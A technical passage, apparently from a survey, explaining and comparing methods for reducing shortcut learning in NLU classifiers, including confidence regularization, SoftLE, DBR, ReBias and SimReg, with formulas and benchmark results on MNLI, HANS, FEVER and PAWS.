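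They found that the usual bias models for MNLI and FEVER were poorly calibrated, and corrected this before training the main model. *Temperature scaling* divides the bias model's logits by one fitted number, which changes its confidence but never its chosen label. *Dirichlet calibration* fits a linear transformation of the log-probabilities and can also change the label. Averaged over five runs, PoE's accuracy on HANS rose from 68.1% to 69.1% with temperature scaling and to 70.7% with Dirichlet calibration, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 82.8% to 83.9% and 84.1%, respectively. On FEVER-Symmetric, PoE's accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.3% with temperature scaling and to 65.9% with Dirichlet calibration.

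These are useful gains for little extra work, but the HANS improvement is smaller than uncalibrated PoE's standard deviation of 3.4 points. Dirichlet calibration also made the bias models more accurate, so temperature scaling better isolates the effect of confidence, which is only about a point on each challenge set. Calibration made almost no difference on MNLI-hard. Calibration lowered learned-mixin's HANS score from 65.5% to 62.7%, though that method already rescales the bias model's prediction through $g(x)$ and the theorem doesn't cover it. In image classification the gains were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a calibration error of the same size does less damage there because the true rule is more certain, as people rarely dispute whether a picture shows a bird.

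## Lowering the model's confidence on biased examples

In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama and colleagues argue that product of experts (PoE) loses in-distribution accuracy because down-weighting effectively shrinks the training set. In a PoE model trained on MNLI with an overlap-based bias model, they found that most of the lost accuracy came from examples that the bias model already solves. As a test of debiasing methods, they suggest that a model that does better on a challenge set because it reasons better should still solve the unambiguous examples that a standard model solves, even when a shortcut would solve them too.

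Their alternative, *confidence regularization*, uses every example at full weight but changes the target. The main model still learns to predict the right label on examples that the shortcut solves, but with less confidence.

### Softening the targets

The method starts with a *teacher*, a network with the same architecture as the main model, trained in the standard way on the full dataset. For each training example, the teacher outputs a probability $\hat p_j$ for each label $j$. A bias model then supplies β, its probability for the correct label. The new target raises the teacher's probabilities to the power 1 − β and rescales them to sum to one:

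$$S(\hat p, \beta)_j = \frac{\hat p_j^{\,1-\beta}}{\sum_k \hat p_k^{\,1-\beta}}, \qquad L = -\sum_j S(\hat p, \beta)_j \log p_m(j)$$

The main model minimises the loss on the right, which is cross-entropy with the softened target in place of the label. Training one network on another's outputs is called distillation, or self-distillation when the two have the same architecture. The targets need to be computed only once, before training the main model. The formula has no strength setting to tune, which is useful because most challenge sets have no development data.

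Suppose the teacher gives three labels the probabilities 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and the first label is correct. With a soft target, the gradient on the correct label's logit is the main model's probability for that label minus the target probability. Training raises the logit when this gradient is negative.

| β | Target | Gradient when the main model gives the right label 0.33 | Gradient when it gives the right label 0.90 |
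|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | −0.57 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.68, 0.19, 0.12 | −0.35 | +0.22 |
| 0.8 | 0.47, 0.28, 0.24 | −0.14 | +0.43 |
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.00 | +0.57 |

Early in training, softening the target works much like down-weighting, since an example with a high β changes the model only a little. But once the main model becomes confident, a down-weighted example can still only raise the right label's probability, while a softened target lowers that probability if it rises above the target. For any β below 1, the softened target also keeps the teacher's ranking of the labels, so the main model still learns which label is most likely on every example.

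One weakness is that the target comes from the teacher instead of the true label. β is low for bias-conflicting examples, so if the teacher gets one wrong, the main model learns the teacher's mistake almost unchanged. This should be uncommon, because the teacher has already trained on the same examples.

Label smoothing and the confidence penalty are older methods of lowering a model's confidence. Label smoothing takes a fixed share of probability from the correct label and spreads it over all the labels, while a confidence penalty adds a term to the loss that rewards high-entropy predictions. Both apply the same rule to every example, so they also lower confidence on bias-conflicting examples, where the main model's training signal most needs to be clear. Confidence regularization leaves the targets for those examples nearly unchanged.

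### Results on three tasks

Utama and colleagues trained BERT five times with each method, using the same bias model for all methods within a task. The MNLI rows appear twice because the researchers used one bias model for word overlap and another for the hypothesis alone.

| Test data | Standard | PoE | Learned-mixin | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (overlap bias model) | 84.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
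| HANS | 61.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 69.1 |
| MNLI (hypothesis-only bias model) | 84.3 | 83.5 | 80.5 | 84.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 76.8 | 79.8 | 79.2 | 78.3 |
| FEVER | 85.8 | 83.3 | 83.1 | 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 57.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| QQP, duplicates | 88.4 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 85.0 |
| QQP, non-duplicates | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.5 |
| PAWS, duplicates | 96.9 | 71.0 | 69.7 | 91.0 |
| PAWS, non-duplicates | 9.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 | 19.8 |

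The result for HANS is the best evidence for the method. Confidence regularization matched PoE's gain of about 8 points (the abstract gives 7) without losing accuracy on MNLI, and its scores varied less between runs. But the gain was uneven, with accuracy rising by 14 points on the subsequence part of HANS, 9 on the constituent part and less than 1 on the lexical overlap part. On non-entailed subsequence pairs, standard BERT got about 6% right and the regularized model got 43%, so the regularized model still wrongly predicted entailment for most of them.

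On MNLI-hard and FEVER-Symmetric, confidence regularization gained less than PoE but kept more in-distribution accuracy. Down-weighting can also preserve most in-distribution accuracy. An older reweighting method, which sets weights based on how strongly word pairs in the claim correlate with each label, lost only 0.3 points on FEVER, scoring 85.5%, and beat confidence regularization on FEVER-Symmetric with 61.7%.

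The method did worst on paraphrases. It raised accuracy on non-duplicate PAWS pairs by only 10 points, compared with 40 for PoE, and still lost more than 3 points on ordinary duplicates. Utama and colleagues trace this to the training data. Overlap features alone are enough to classify almost 80% of QQP's training examples correctly, and the bias model gives the right label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% for MNLI. Most of the softened targets in QQP are therefore close to uniform, and the main model can learn little from them about which questions are duplicates.

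Some of the gain on HANS does not depend on knowing which examples are biased. When Utama and colleagues trained a model on the teacher's unscaled outputs, it scored 64.4%, so self-distillation alone accounted for 3.3 of the 8 points. When they instead weighted the ordinary loss by the scaled probability of the correct label, the model scored 65.3% on HANS and 84.7% on MNLI, slightly above standard training. This down-weighting is mild, because the scaled probability never falls below one third if the teacher ranks the correct label first. PoE may therefore lose accuracy because it nearly removes some examples, not because it down-weights examples in general.

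### Using the teacher's own confidence

Confidence regularization needs a bias model. In *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, He, Deng and colleagues (2024) propose *soft label encoding* (SoftLE), which instead uses the teacher's confidence as the sign of a shortcut. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* provides some support for this. Utama and colleagues tracked BERT's losses during standard training on MNLI and found that the loss on the easiest quarter of each batch fell below 0.1 while most losses were still high. They think this may reflect shortcuts.

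SoftLE adds a dummy class to the task. If the teacher's confidence $c$ on an example exceeds a threshold of about 0.9, the method moves part of the correct label's probability to the dummy class. In an earlier version of the paper, He, Deng and colleagues (2023) give the amount as

$$s = \log_{1.48}(c + 0.2)$$

For a confidence of 0.99, $s$ is 0.44, so an MNLI label of (0, 1, 0) becomes (0, 0.56, 0, 0.44). Examples below the threshold keep their original labels. The main model trains on the original labels for two epochs and then on the softened ones, and at test time it ignores the dummy class.

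Although the labels look similar to those of confidence regularization, the loss behaves differently. Let $p_d$ be the main model's probability for the dummy class and $q_y$ its probability for the correct label after dropping that class and rescaling. The loss on a softened example then splits into two parts:

$$L = -(1-s)\log q_y \;-\; \big[(1-s)\log(1-p_d) + s\log p_d\big]$$

The first part is the usual loss multiplied by 1 − s, so it reweights examples, with weights between about 0.54 and 0.76. The second part trains the network to predict how confident the teacher was. The formula does not make the main model less certain among the real labels, because all the removed probability goes to a class that is dropped at test time.

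The threshold also selects most examples. As the teacher converged on FEVER, its confidence exceeded 0.9 on more than 90% of ordinary examples and about 80% of challenge examples. High confidence is a weak sign of a shortcut, since a good classifier should also be confident on easy examples that it solves without one. In practice, SoftLE gives the minority of examples on which the teacher is less confident up to twice the weight of the rest.

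SoftLE raised BERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 87.5% on FEVER and from 55.1% to 60.3% on FEVER-Symmetric. With RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 63.2% on FEVER-Symmetric but fell by 0.2 points on FEVER. Without the two epochs on ordinary labels, BERT reached only 57.7% on FEVER-Symmetric. On MNLI, SoftLE raised HANS accuracy from 62.4% to 68.1% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 84.5% to 81.2%. That loss of 3.3 points is about twice what PoE lost in the comparison above, though He, Deng and colleagues describe in-distribution accuracy as satisfactory.

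### Comparing predictions with and without shortcut tokens

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, act on the input instead of the label. Their method, divergence-based regularization, masks the words that a standard model depends on most and penalises the main model if its prediction changes. To find those words, they fine-tune BERT normally and apply integrated gradients, a technique that estimates each token's contribution to the score of the correct label. They treat the top three tokens in each example as shortcut tokens. The main model's loss is

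$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\text{JSD}\big(p_{\text{masked}},\, p_{\text{original}}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual cross-entropy and λ is 1.5 or 3, depending on the task. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how far two distributions are from their average, and is zero when they are identical. If the masked sentences leave the label unclear, the penalty pulls the prediction for the full sentences towards uncertainty, while the cross-entropy pulls it back towards the label.

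The task may require the three tokens. Masking "excellent" in a film review, for example, removes the evidence for a positive label. Li and colleagues therefore mask at random, with a probability that depends on how confidently a small bias model predicts the label from the three tokens alone.

| Test data | Standard | DBR, always masking | DBR, random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
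| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Random masking did better than constant masking on every test, most clearly on FEVER-Symmetric, where constant masking brought no improvement. Overall, the results resemble those of confidence regularization, with moderate gains on challenge sets and almost no loss elsewhere.

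It's less clear that the method has found shortcuts. The small bias model reached 97% accuracy on held-out pairs from MNLI's training set using three tokens from each, far above the 84.5% that BERT reaches on new examples with both sentences. This is probably because the procedure picks tokens by their contribution to the *correct* label, using a network already trained on those examples, so the choice of tokens and the vectors that represent them can reveal the answer. Some of the words it picked are plausible shortcuts, such as "not", "no" and "never" for contradiction, but those it linked to entailment include "the" and "and". When Li and colleagues stopped masking the most frequent uninformative words, the HANS score rose slightly to 68.9%.

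### Calibration

Neural classifiers tend to be overconfident, so lowering their confidence can also improve calibration. A common measure is expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. On MNLI, Utama and colleagues measured an error of 9.0 for standard BERT, 9.9 for learned-mixin, 7.7 for PoE and 5.4 for confidence regularization. On the non-entailed subsequence pairs in HANS, the regularized model was less confident overall, and its more confident predictions were more likely to be correct, so its confidence indicated likely errors better than standard BERT's did.

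This improvement probably depends on the dataset, because the softened targets don't estimate how likely each label is. On ordinary test data, a model should be highly confident about a pair that both the shortcut and the teacher solve easily, so a target of 0.47 is too low. Few MNLI examples have targets like that, but many QQP examples do, so a model trained on QQP could become underconfident. Utama and colleagues measured calibration only on MNLI. DBR also lowered the confidence of predictions, most visibly on FEVER and PAWS, but this doesn't establish better calibration without a comparison to accuracy.

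### Is the trade-off avoided?

Any method that stops a model from using a shortcut should lose some in-distribution accuracy, because on ordinary test data the shortcut helps when the sentences leave the label uncertain. A better method can recover only the accuracy lost because the model learned less about the task. When Utama and colleagues added the bias model back to their PoE model at test time, accuracy on MNLI returned to BERT's level, but accuracy on HANS fell back. The PoE model may have learned the task well and lacked only the shortcut, or the bias model may have supplied correct answers on examples the main model had never learned to solve.

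On MNLI, at least, confidence regularization avoids most of the loss in accuracy, though it scores slightly lower on HANS than reweighting and PoE. In their study of unknown biases, Utama and colleagues tested all three methods with the same bias model, a copy of BERT trained on a small sample. Confidence regularization scored 83.9% on MNLI and 67.7% on HANS, compared with 81.4% and 68.6% for reweighting and 80.7% and 68.5% for PoE.

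Calibrating the bias model can achieve this result without softening the main model's targets. When Xiong and colleagues calibrated the overconfident overlap-based bias model, PoE did about as well as confidence regularization on both MNLI and HANS. With a bias model for unknown shortcuts, calibration raised PoE's accuracy from 80.7% to 82.3% on MNLI and from 69.0% to 70.7% on HANS. The hypothesis-only bias model was already underconfident, and calibrating it lowered MNLI accuracy by half a point.

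Another option, which Utama and colleagues call annealing, is to flatten the bias model's predictions gradually during training so that the loss moves towards the standard one. For PoE, this recovered 1.2 points on MNLI but lost 1.7 on HANS. When they annealed reweighting on QQP all the way to standard training, the gain on PAWS disappeared, so a model can still learn a shortcut late in training.

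Xiong and colleagues point out that FEVER's ordinary development set has a different mix of labels from its training set, which can let a debiased model score higher there than a standard one. A gain of a point or two on the development set, such as those from SoftLE and DBR, therefore doesn't show that the model has improved on data like its training data.

QQP gives the clearest sign that the trade-off remains. Li and colleagues put their own results beside figures for earlier methods:

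| Method | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| DBR | 90.7 | 41.8 |
| Confidence regularization | 89.0 | 43.0 |
| Learned-mixin | 86.6 | 56.8 |
| Reweighting | 85.2 | 57.4 |

Methods with higher accuracy on PAWS have lower accuracy on QQP. The methods that lower confidence keep more of their accuracy on ordinary examples because they change the model less. None of the five would beat the score of about 70% that a classifier would get on PAWS by labeling every pair a non-duplicate.

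The shortage of bias-conflicting examples in QQP seems to be the main obstacle. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the training data and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so, standard BERT reached 71.6% and confidence regularization 77.1%. In the same experiment, PoE got 93% of the non-duplicates right but lost much of its accuracy on the duplicates.

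## Steering internal representations by similarity to another model

A classifier's earlier layers turn an input into a vector, its *representation*, and the last layer turns that vector into a prediction. Product of experts (PoE) and confidence regularization both define their losses on the prediction. Training with these losses changes the earlier layers too, but doesn't require them to remove the shortcut from the representation. A network can score higher on HANS by computing word overlap as before and giving it less weight in the last layer.

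In *Learning from Others*, Igbaria and Belinkov (2024) argue that this repair is superficial, because the shortcut may return when the model is fine-tuned on more data or moved to a similar task. They build on *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021), which found that traces of the shortcut were easier to detect in models with higher accuracy on challenge sets. Igbaria and Belinkov therefore train the representations directly, by comparing them with those of a second network.

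Most of the methods below penalise similarity to a network that relies on the shortcut, or reward similarity to one that relies on it less. They don't try to delete a named feature, because a biased feature such as the word "not" can be part of a sentence's meaning.

### Comparing networks of different widths

BERT represents a sentence pair as a vector of 768 numbers, a small version called TinyBERT uses 128, and an overlap-based bias model may use 70. Vectors of different lengths cannot be subtracted from each other, and even if the lengths matched, the difference would mean little, because a given coordinate in one network need not correspond to the same coordinate in another.

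The way around this is to compare relations between examples. Both networks process the same batch of $m$ inputs. For each network, one computes the similarity of every pair of inputs, which gives an $m \times m$ matrix whatever the width. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) then measures how far the two matrices agree. It is large when pairs of inputs that are close together in one network are also close together in the other. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), from Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, rescales HSIC to lie between 0 and 1. In the form that *MIPIC* (2026) gives, with similarity matrices $K$ and $L$:

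$$\text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(m-1)^2}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}$$

The matrix $H = I - \frac{1}{m}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts averages. HSIC then amounts to multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and summing the products.

Take a batch of four sentence pairs. The first two have high word overlap and the last two have low overlap, while the first and third are entailed. A bias model of width 1 represents only the overlap, as 1, 1, −1, −1. The main model has width 2 and represents overlap strongly and entailment weakly, with the vectors (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Using dot products as similarities gives

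$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 & -3 & -5 \\ 3 & 5 & -5 & -3 \\ -3 & -5 & 5 & 3 \\ -5 & -3 & 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The averages are already zero. Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives 64. The same sum is 272 for $K$ with itself and 16 for $L$ with itself, so CKA is $64/\sqrt{272 \times 16} = 0.97$. If the main model instead represented overlap with size 1 and entailment with size 2, CKA would fall to 0.24, while its CKA with a network that represented only entailment would rise from 0.24 to 0.97. Pushing the main model away from the first network or pulling it towards the second would therefore have the same effect in this example.

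The example also shows that high similarity to an unbiased network means only that the shortcut takes up little of the representation. The main model that reaches 0.97 with the entailment-only network still has overlap in its first coordinate, where a linear classifier could read it without error.

*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that CKA between unrelated random representations can approach 1 when the width is much larger than the number of examples, and that a debiased estimator corrects this. The methods below compute similarity on batches of 64 to 256 examples, often with several hundred coordinates each, so their raw values may be inflated.

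### ReBias: independence from a texture network

Image classifiers often recognise an object by local texture, for example a swan by the water around it. Nobody can list all textures and label every image with one, so methods that need shortcut labels don't apply. But it's easy to build a network that sees little except texture, by shrinking its *receptive field*, the patch of the image that can affect a single unit. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, use such a network $g$ as the thing to avoid. Their method, ReBias, trains the main network $f$ with

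$$\min_f \Big\{ L(f) + \lambda \max_g \big( \text{HSIC}(f, g) - \lambda_g L(g) \big) \Big\}$$

where $L$ is the classification loss and both λs are 1. The two networks take turns. The texture network learns to classify well and, at the same time, to stay as dependent on the main network as it can. The main network learns to classify well while reducing that dependence. Because the texture network keeps adapting, the main network can't escape by differing from one particular texture network in some trivial way.

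With the radial basis function kernel that Bahng and colleagues use for similarity, HSIC is zero only if the two outputs are statistically independent. For linear networks and normally distributed inputs, they prove that independence means the two networks respond to orthogonal directions in the input. They have no full theory for the nonlinear case, but they show that when $g$ is fixed and represents two images as relatively similar, the penalty pushes $f$ to represent them as different, and vice versa, so the networks become insensitive to different features.

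When texture predicts the label, $f$ and $g$ can't be fully independent, because two networks that both predict the same label well must depend on each other. The penalty therefore has to be balanced against the classification loss. Bahng and colleagues accept this compromise, and they don't want $f$ to ignore every signal that $g$ captures.

Their main test is Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. Each digit has its own colour, which appears with probability ρ in training and at random in the test set. The texture network here looks at one pixel at a time, so it can learn colour but not shape. Chakraborty and Das (2021), in *RC2020 Report*, reran the experiment with the original code and extended it to weaker shortcuts:

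| ρ | Standard, original | ReBias, original | Standard, rerun | ReBias, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4 | 22.7 | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| 0.997 | 33.4 | 64.2 | 48.6 | 62.0 |
| 0.995 | 72.1 | 76.0 | 73.0 | 75.8 |
| 0.990 | 89.1 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 87.6 |
| 0.950 | – | – | 96.9 | 96.5 |
| 0.900 | – | – | 98.1 | 97.9 |

In the rerun, the ReBias scores were within about two points of the original figures, but the baseline scores were not. At ρ = 0.997, where ReBias had its largest gain, standard training scored 15 points higher than before, which cut the gain from 31 points to 13. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) reports that Hong and Yang measured 62.5% for standard training in the same setting, which would leave almost no gain. At ρ = 0.99 and below, ReBias scored slightly lower than standard training, even though a colour that matches the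 digit 90% of the time is still a strong shortcut.

Bahng and colleagues reported small gains on all three measures they used with a version of ImageNet that has nine broad classes. Accuracy rose from 90.8% to 91.9% on the ordinary test images, from 88.8% to 90.5% when they averaged over combinations of class and texture so that unusual combinations counted as much as common ones, and from 24.9% to 29.6% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an ImageNet-trained network misclassifies.

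Chakraborty and Das could not reproduce this. Their graphics card limited them to batches of 16 images instead of 128, and the gradients exploded after the first epoch. Adding up gradients over eight small batches didn't help, and it couldn't have restored the missing comparisons, since eight matrices of 16 images leave out most of the pairs in one matrix of 128. The original team confirmed that HSIC needs large batches. The failed rerun is therefore better evidence that the method needs a lot of memory than that it is inaccurate. Hong and Yang's comparison counts more against ReBias, which scored the same as standard training on all three tests, at 94.0%, 92.7% and 30.5%.

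For video, Bahng and colleagues used a network without access to motion as the biased model. In a ten-class task, accuracy on clips of mime artists, who perform actions without the usual props or scenery, rose from 18.9% to 22.4%, a small gain that left accuracy low.

### SimReg: pulling towards an unbiased network

ReBias only trains a model to differ from another network. Igbaria and Belinkov's method, SimReg, can also train a model to resemble one. It replaces ReBias's min-max game with a fixed second network and one extra loss term. The method has three stages.

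First, they train a bias model $f_b$. For known shortcuts this is an overlap-based or partial-input model, and for unknown shortcuts it is TinyBERT or a bag-of-words model. Second, they split the training set $D$ by the bias model's predictions:

$$D_B = \{x_i \in D : f_b(x_i) = y_i \ \text{and}\ c(f_b(x_i)) > c_t\}, \qquad D_U = D \setminus D_B$$

where $c$ is the bias model's confidence and $c_t$ a threshold of 0.65 or 0.8, which they chose by looking for a spike in the confidence histogram. They train a fresh copy of BERT, the *guidance model*, on $D_U$ alone. Third, they train the main model on all of $D$ with the loss

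$$L = \sum_{i \in B} L_{\text{CE}}\big(f_m(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \cdot \text{sim}(Z_m, Z_g)$$

Here $B$ is a batch, $Z_m$ and $Z_g$ are the two models' representations of it, and sim is CKA with dot-product similarity. A negative λ pulls the main model towards the guidance model. In the pushing version, $f_b$ replaces the guidance model, λ is positive, and there is no second stage.

The similarity term applies only to batches from $D_B$, while batches from $D_U$ get plain cross-entropy. The guidance model has never trained on the examples in $D_B$, so it has to represent them with features it learned from examples where the shortcut wasn't enough, and the main model learns to represent them in a similar way. Igbaria and Belinkov average the token vectors in each layer, and they sum CKA over BERT's last three layers when pulling the main model's representations toward the guidance model's.

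For known shortcuts, the results over three seeds were as follows. The two MNLI rows come from separate experiments with different bias models.

| Test data | BERT | PoE | Confidence reg. | SimReg, pull | SimReg, push | Guidance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (hypothesis-only) | 83.9 | 82.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 83.0 | 79.1 |
| MNLI-hard | 76.9 | 79.5 | 78.4 | 79.2 | 77.9 | 78.5 |
| MNLI (overlap) | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
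| HANS | 63.6 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 70.5 | 68.5 | 70.6 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 78.0 | 85.2 | 80.9 | 84.1 | 66.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 58.4 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 60.3 | 61.8 |
| QQP | 91.0 | 90.5 | 87.4 | 89.8 | 90.8 | 89.1 |
| PAWS | 33.3 | 34.7 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 39.0 | 39.6 |

Pulling gave the best HANS and PAWS scores of the debiasing methods in this comparison, while PoE stayed ahead on FEVER-Symmetric and MNLI-hard. The FEVER results justify training a main model as well as its unbiased guide. The guide lost 19 points of ordinary accuracy and the main model only 5, with the same score on the challenge set, so the examples in $D_B$ were worth keeping. For word overlap, though, the main model did no better than its guide on HANS and only half a point better on MNLI.

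SimReg's lead on HANS comes from the entailed half, where it scored 86.4%, compared with 77.7% for PoE and 72.3% for confidence regularization. On the non-entailed half, SimReg scored 54.6%, slightly below PoE (55.4%) and further below confidence regularization (60.9%), though all three beat standard BERT (28.1%). SimReg's higher overall score therefore reflects a real advantage in recognizing true entailments, not in rejecting false ones as the score might suggest.

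The method's lead over PoE on PAWS depends on which PoE result is used. PoE got roughly 56% of PAWS right in Utama and colleagues' experiments, compared with 34.7% here, though it lost more accuracy on QQP. The method's 41.4% is also far below the roughly 70% achieved by always answering "non-duplicate".

### Why pulling beat pushing

Pulling did better than pushing on all four challenge sets, by one to two and a half points. The gap was wider in a synthetic experiment, where Igbaria and Belinkov added a token to the start of every MNLI input. The token gave the correct label 95% of the time, and they tested the models on cases where it was wrong. Standard BERT scored 41.8%, the pushed model 49.0% and the pulled model 61.0%. A model trained without the tokens scored about 82%, so both debiased models still relied considerably on the token. This test favours pulling, because the guide was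 the model trained without the tokens, and nobody has an unbiased model that good in practice.

The effect of λ is more telling:

| Strength (size of λ) | Pull, token wrong | Push, token wrong | Push, token right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7 | 12.2 | 99.6 |
| 10 | 60.2 | 49.8 | 96.8 |
| 100 | 61.0 | 32.3 | 33.5 |

Pulling worked at every strength. Pushing worked only at 10, and at 100 the classifier collapsed to guessing among three labels.

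The likely reason is that resembling one network is a much more specific goal than differing from another. Many representations differ from the bias model's, and most are useless for the task. Pushing the main model away from the bias model also conflicts with the labels. The bias model is confident and correct on every example in $D_B$, so a main model that separates those examples by label will resemble it to some degree, and a strong penalty on that resemblance makes the main model stop separating them. A good guide also separates them, so pulling the main model toward it mostly agrees with cross-entropy. *Do regularization methods for shortcut mitigation work as intended?* (2025) describes the wider problem as balancing reducing shortcut use against keeping the information that the task needs.

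However, pushing reduced ordinary accuracy less on FEVER, QQP and the overlap version of MNLI, and it needs no guidance model.

### Which parts of SimReg matter

Igbaria and Belinkov removed parts of the pulling version on MNLI, using TinyBERT as the bias model:

| Version | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BERT | 84.2 | 63.5 |
| Full method | 81.9 | 71.4 |
| Bag-of-words bias model | 82.8 | 70.7 |
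| Pretrained BERT as the guide | 82.3 | 58.1 |
| Similarity term on all training examples | 84.2 | 61.3 |

The method did worse on HANS than standard training when the guide had only been pretrained. So the gain comes from what the guide learned on $D_U$, rather than from similarity to just any network. Extending the similarity term to the whole training set also removed the entire gain. This supports restricting the term to $D_B$, but it is hard to explain fully. One possible explanation is that drawing separate batches from $D_U$ shows the main model those examples more often than ordinary sampling would, which is a form of reweighting. The result with the pretrained guide is evidence against this being the whole explanation, unless that guide did enough damage to hide the benefit of reweighting.

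The choice of layers also matters. Both networks start from the same pretrained BERT, and their lower layers stay similar after fine-tuning. Without SimReg, the CKA between the main model and the guide was above 0.9 in most of the lower layers but 0.59 in the last layer, which SimReg raised to 0.96. In the synthetic test, pulling a single layer toward a guide worked best when the layer was deep, whereas pushing a single layer away from one had little effect.

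*Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) trained networks to match specialist teachers at up to 17 intermediate layers. Matching five to nine layers worked about as well as matching all 17. When the networks matched the teacher only at the final classification head, accuracy fell and bias rose in every experiment. This is fairly direct evidence that matching outputs alone is too weak a constraint, at least for this kind of teacher.

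### Unknown shortcuts and a stronger model

The same procedure works with a weak network as the bias model, so nobody has to name the shortcut. The challenge-set gains were larger in this setting, and so were some of the costs:

| Test data | BERT | PoE | Confidence reg. | SimReg, pull | Guidance model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.2 | 81.4 | 83.4 | 81.9 | 77.4 |
| HANS | 63.5 | 68.8 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 64.1 |
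| FEVER | 86.0 | 82.3 | 86.0 | 84.3 | 84.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric | 58.2 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 62.4 | 61.3 |
| QQP | 91.1 | 89.8 | 88.4 | 84.4 | 82.9 |
| PAWS | 33.3 | 40.8 | 32.3 | 50.6 | 48.7 |

PAWS accuracy rose by 17 points, but QQP accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. The guide scored only 82.9% on QQP, probably because a small network already solves most QQP pairs, leaving the guide few ordinary pairs to learn from. A main model trained to closely resemble such a guide acquires its weaknesses too. Igbaria and Belinkov list this dependence on the guide as a limitation. The training set must contain enough examples that the shortcut doesn't solve, and the weak network must learn the shortcut without also solving examples that don't contain it.

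They also repeated some experiments with DeBERTa-V3, a stronger pretrained model than BERT. Its baseline accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS was 56.7%, about twice BERT's. Pulling against known overlap raised this to 72.8%, compared with 63.7% for pushing and 61.8% for confidence regularization, and lowered MNLI accuracy from 89.9% to 89.5%. With an unknown shortcut, pulling reached 66.8%, while confidence regularization scored slightly below standard training. The gain on MNLI-hard was small, from 85.2% to 86.5%. Accuracy on PAWS rose from 55.7% to 67.0%, but QQP accuracy fell from 89.9% to 86.3%.

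### Retraining the classification layer

If a debiased representation no longer favours the shortcut, training a new last layer on it shouldn't make the classifier rely on the shortcut again. Igbaria and Belinkov tested this by refitting the classification layer of each debiased BERT on the ordinary training data, which still contains the shortcut. The table gives accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS before and after refitting.

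| Method | Known shortcut, before | After | Unknown shortcut, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 28.1 | 30.1 | 28.1 | 30.1 |
| Confidence regularization | 60.9 | 7.0 | 36.3 | 20.5 |
| PoE | 55.4 | 40.5 | 56.4 | 33.7 |
| SimReg, pull | 54.6 | 42.5 | 64.8 | 41.6 |

With the new layer, confidence regularization did worse than standard BERT. SimReg kept the most accuracy in both settings, which is the best evidence that it changed the representation and not just how it was used. But it lost about two thirds of its gain when the shortcut was unknown. When the shortcut was known, it led PoE by two points, well within the variation between seeds.

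Results on the other tasks were similar. On PAWS with a known shortcut, SimReg kept 42.1% after retraining and PoE 34.1%. On FEVER-Symmetric and MNLI-hard, PoE was ahead by a few tenths of a point. With an unknown shortcut on FEVER, SimReg scored 61.3% and PoE 59.1%. Training on representations therefore makes the shortcut harder to recover in some cases, but a simple linear layer can still recover much of it.

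### Contrastive methods

*Contrastive learning* adjusts the distances between individual examples instead of matching whole similarity matrices. It pulls some examples (positives) closer to a given example, called the *anchor*, and pushes others (negatives) away. If positives share the anchor's label and negatives don't, a model can still do well in ordinary contrastive training by using the shortcut, because many positives also share the anchor's shortcut feature. Debiasing versions choose pairs so that grouping examples by the shortcut feature would be wrong.

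Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, do this for sentence pairs with a method called debiasing contrastive learning (DCT). Let $h_i$ be the anchor's representation, $P_i$ its positives and $N_i$ its negatives. The loss is

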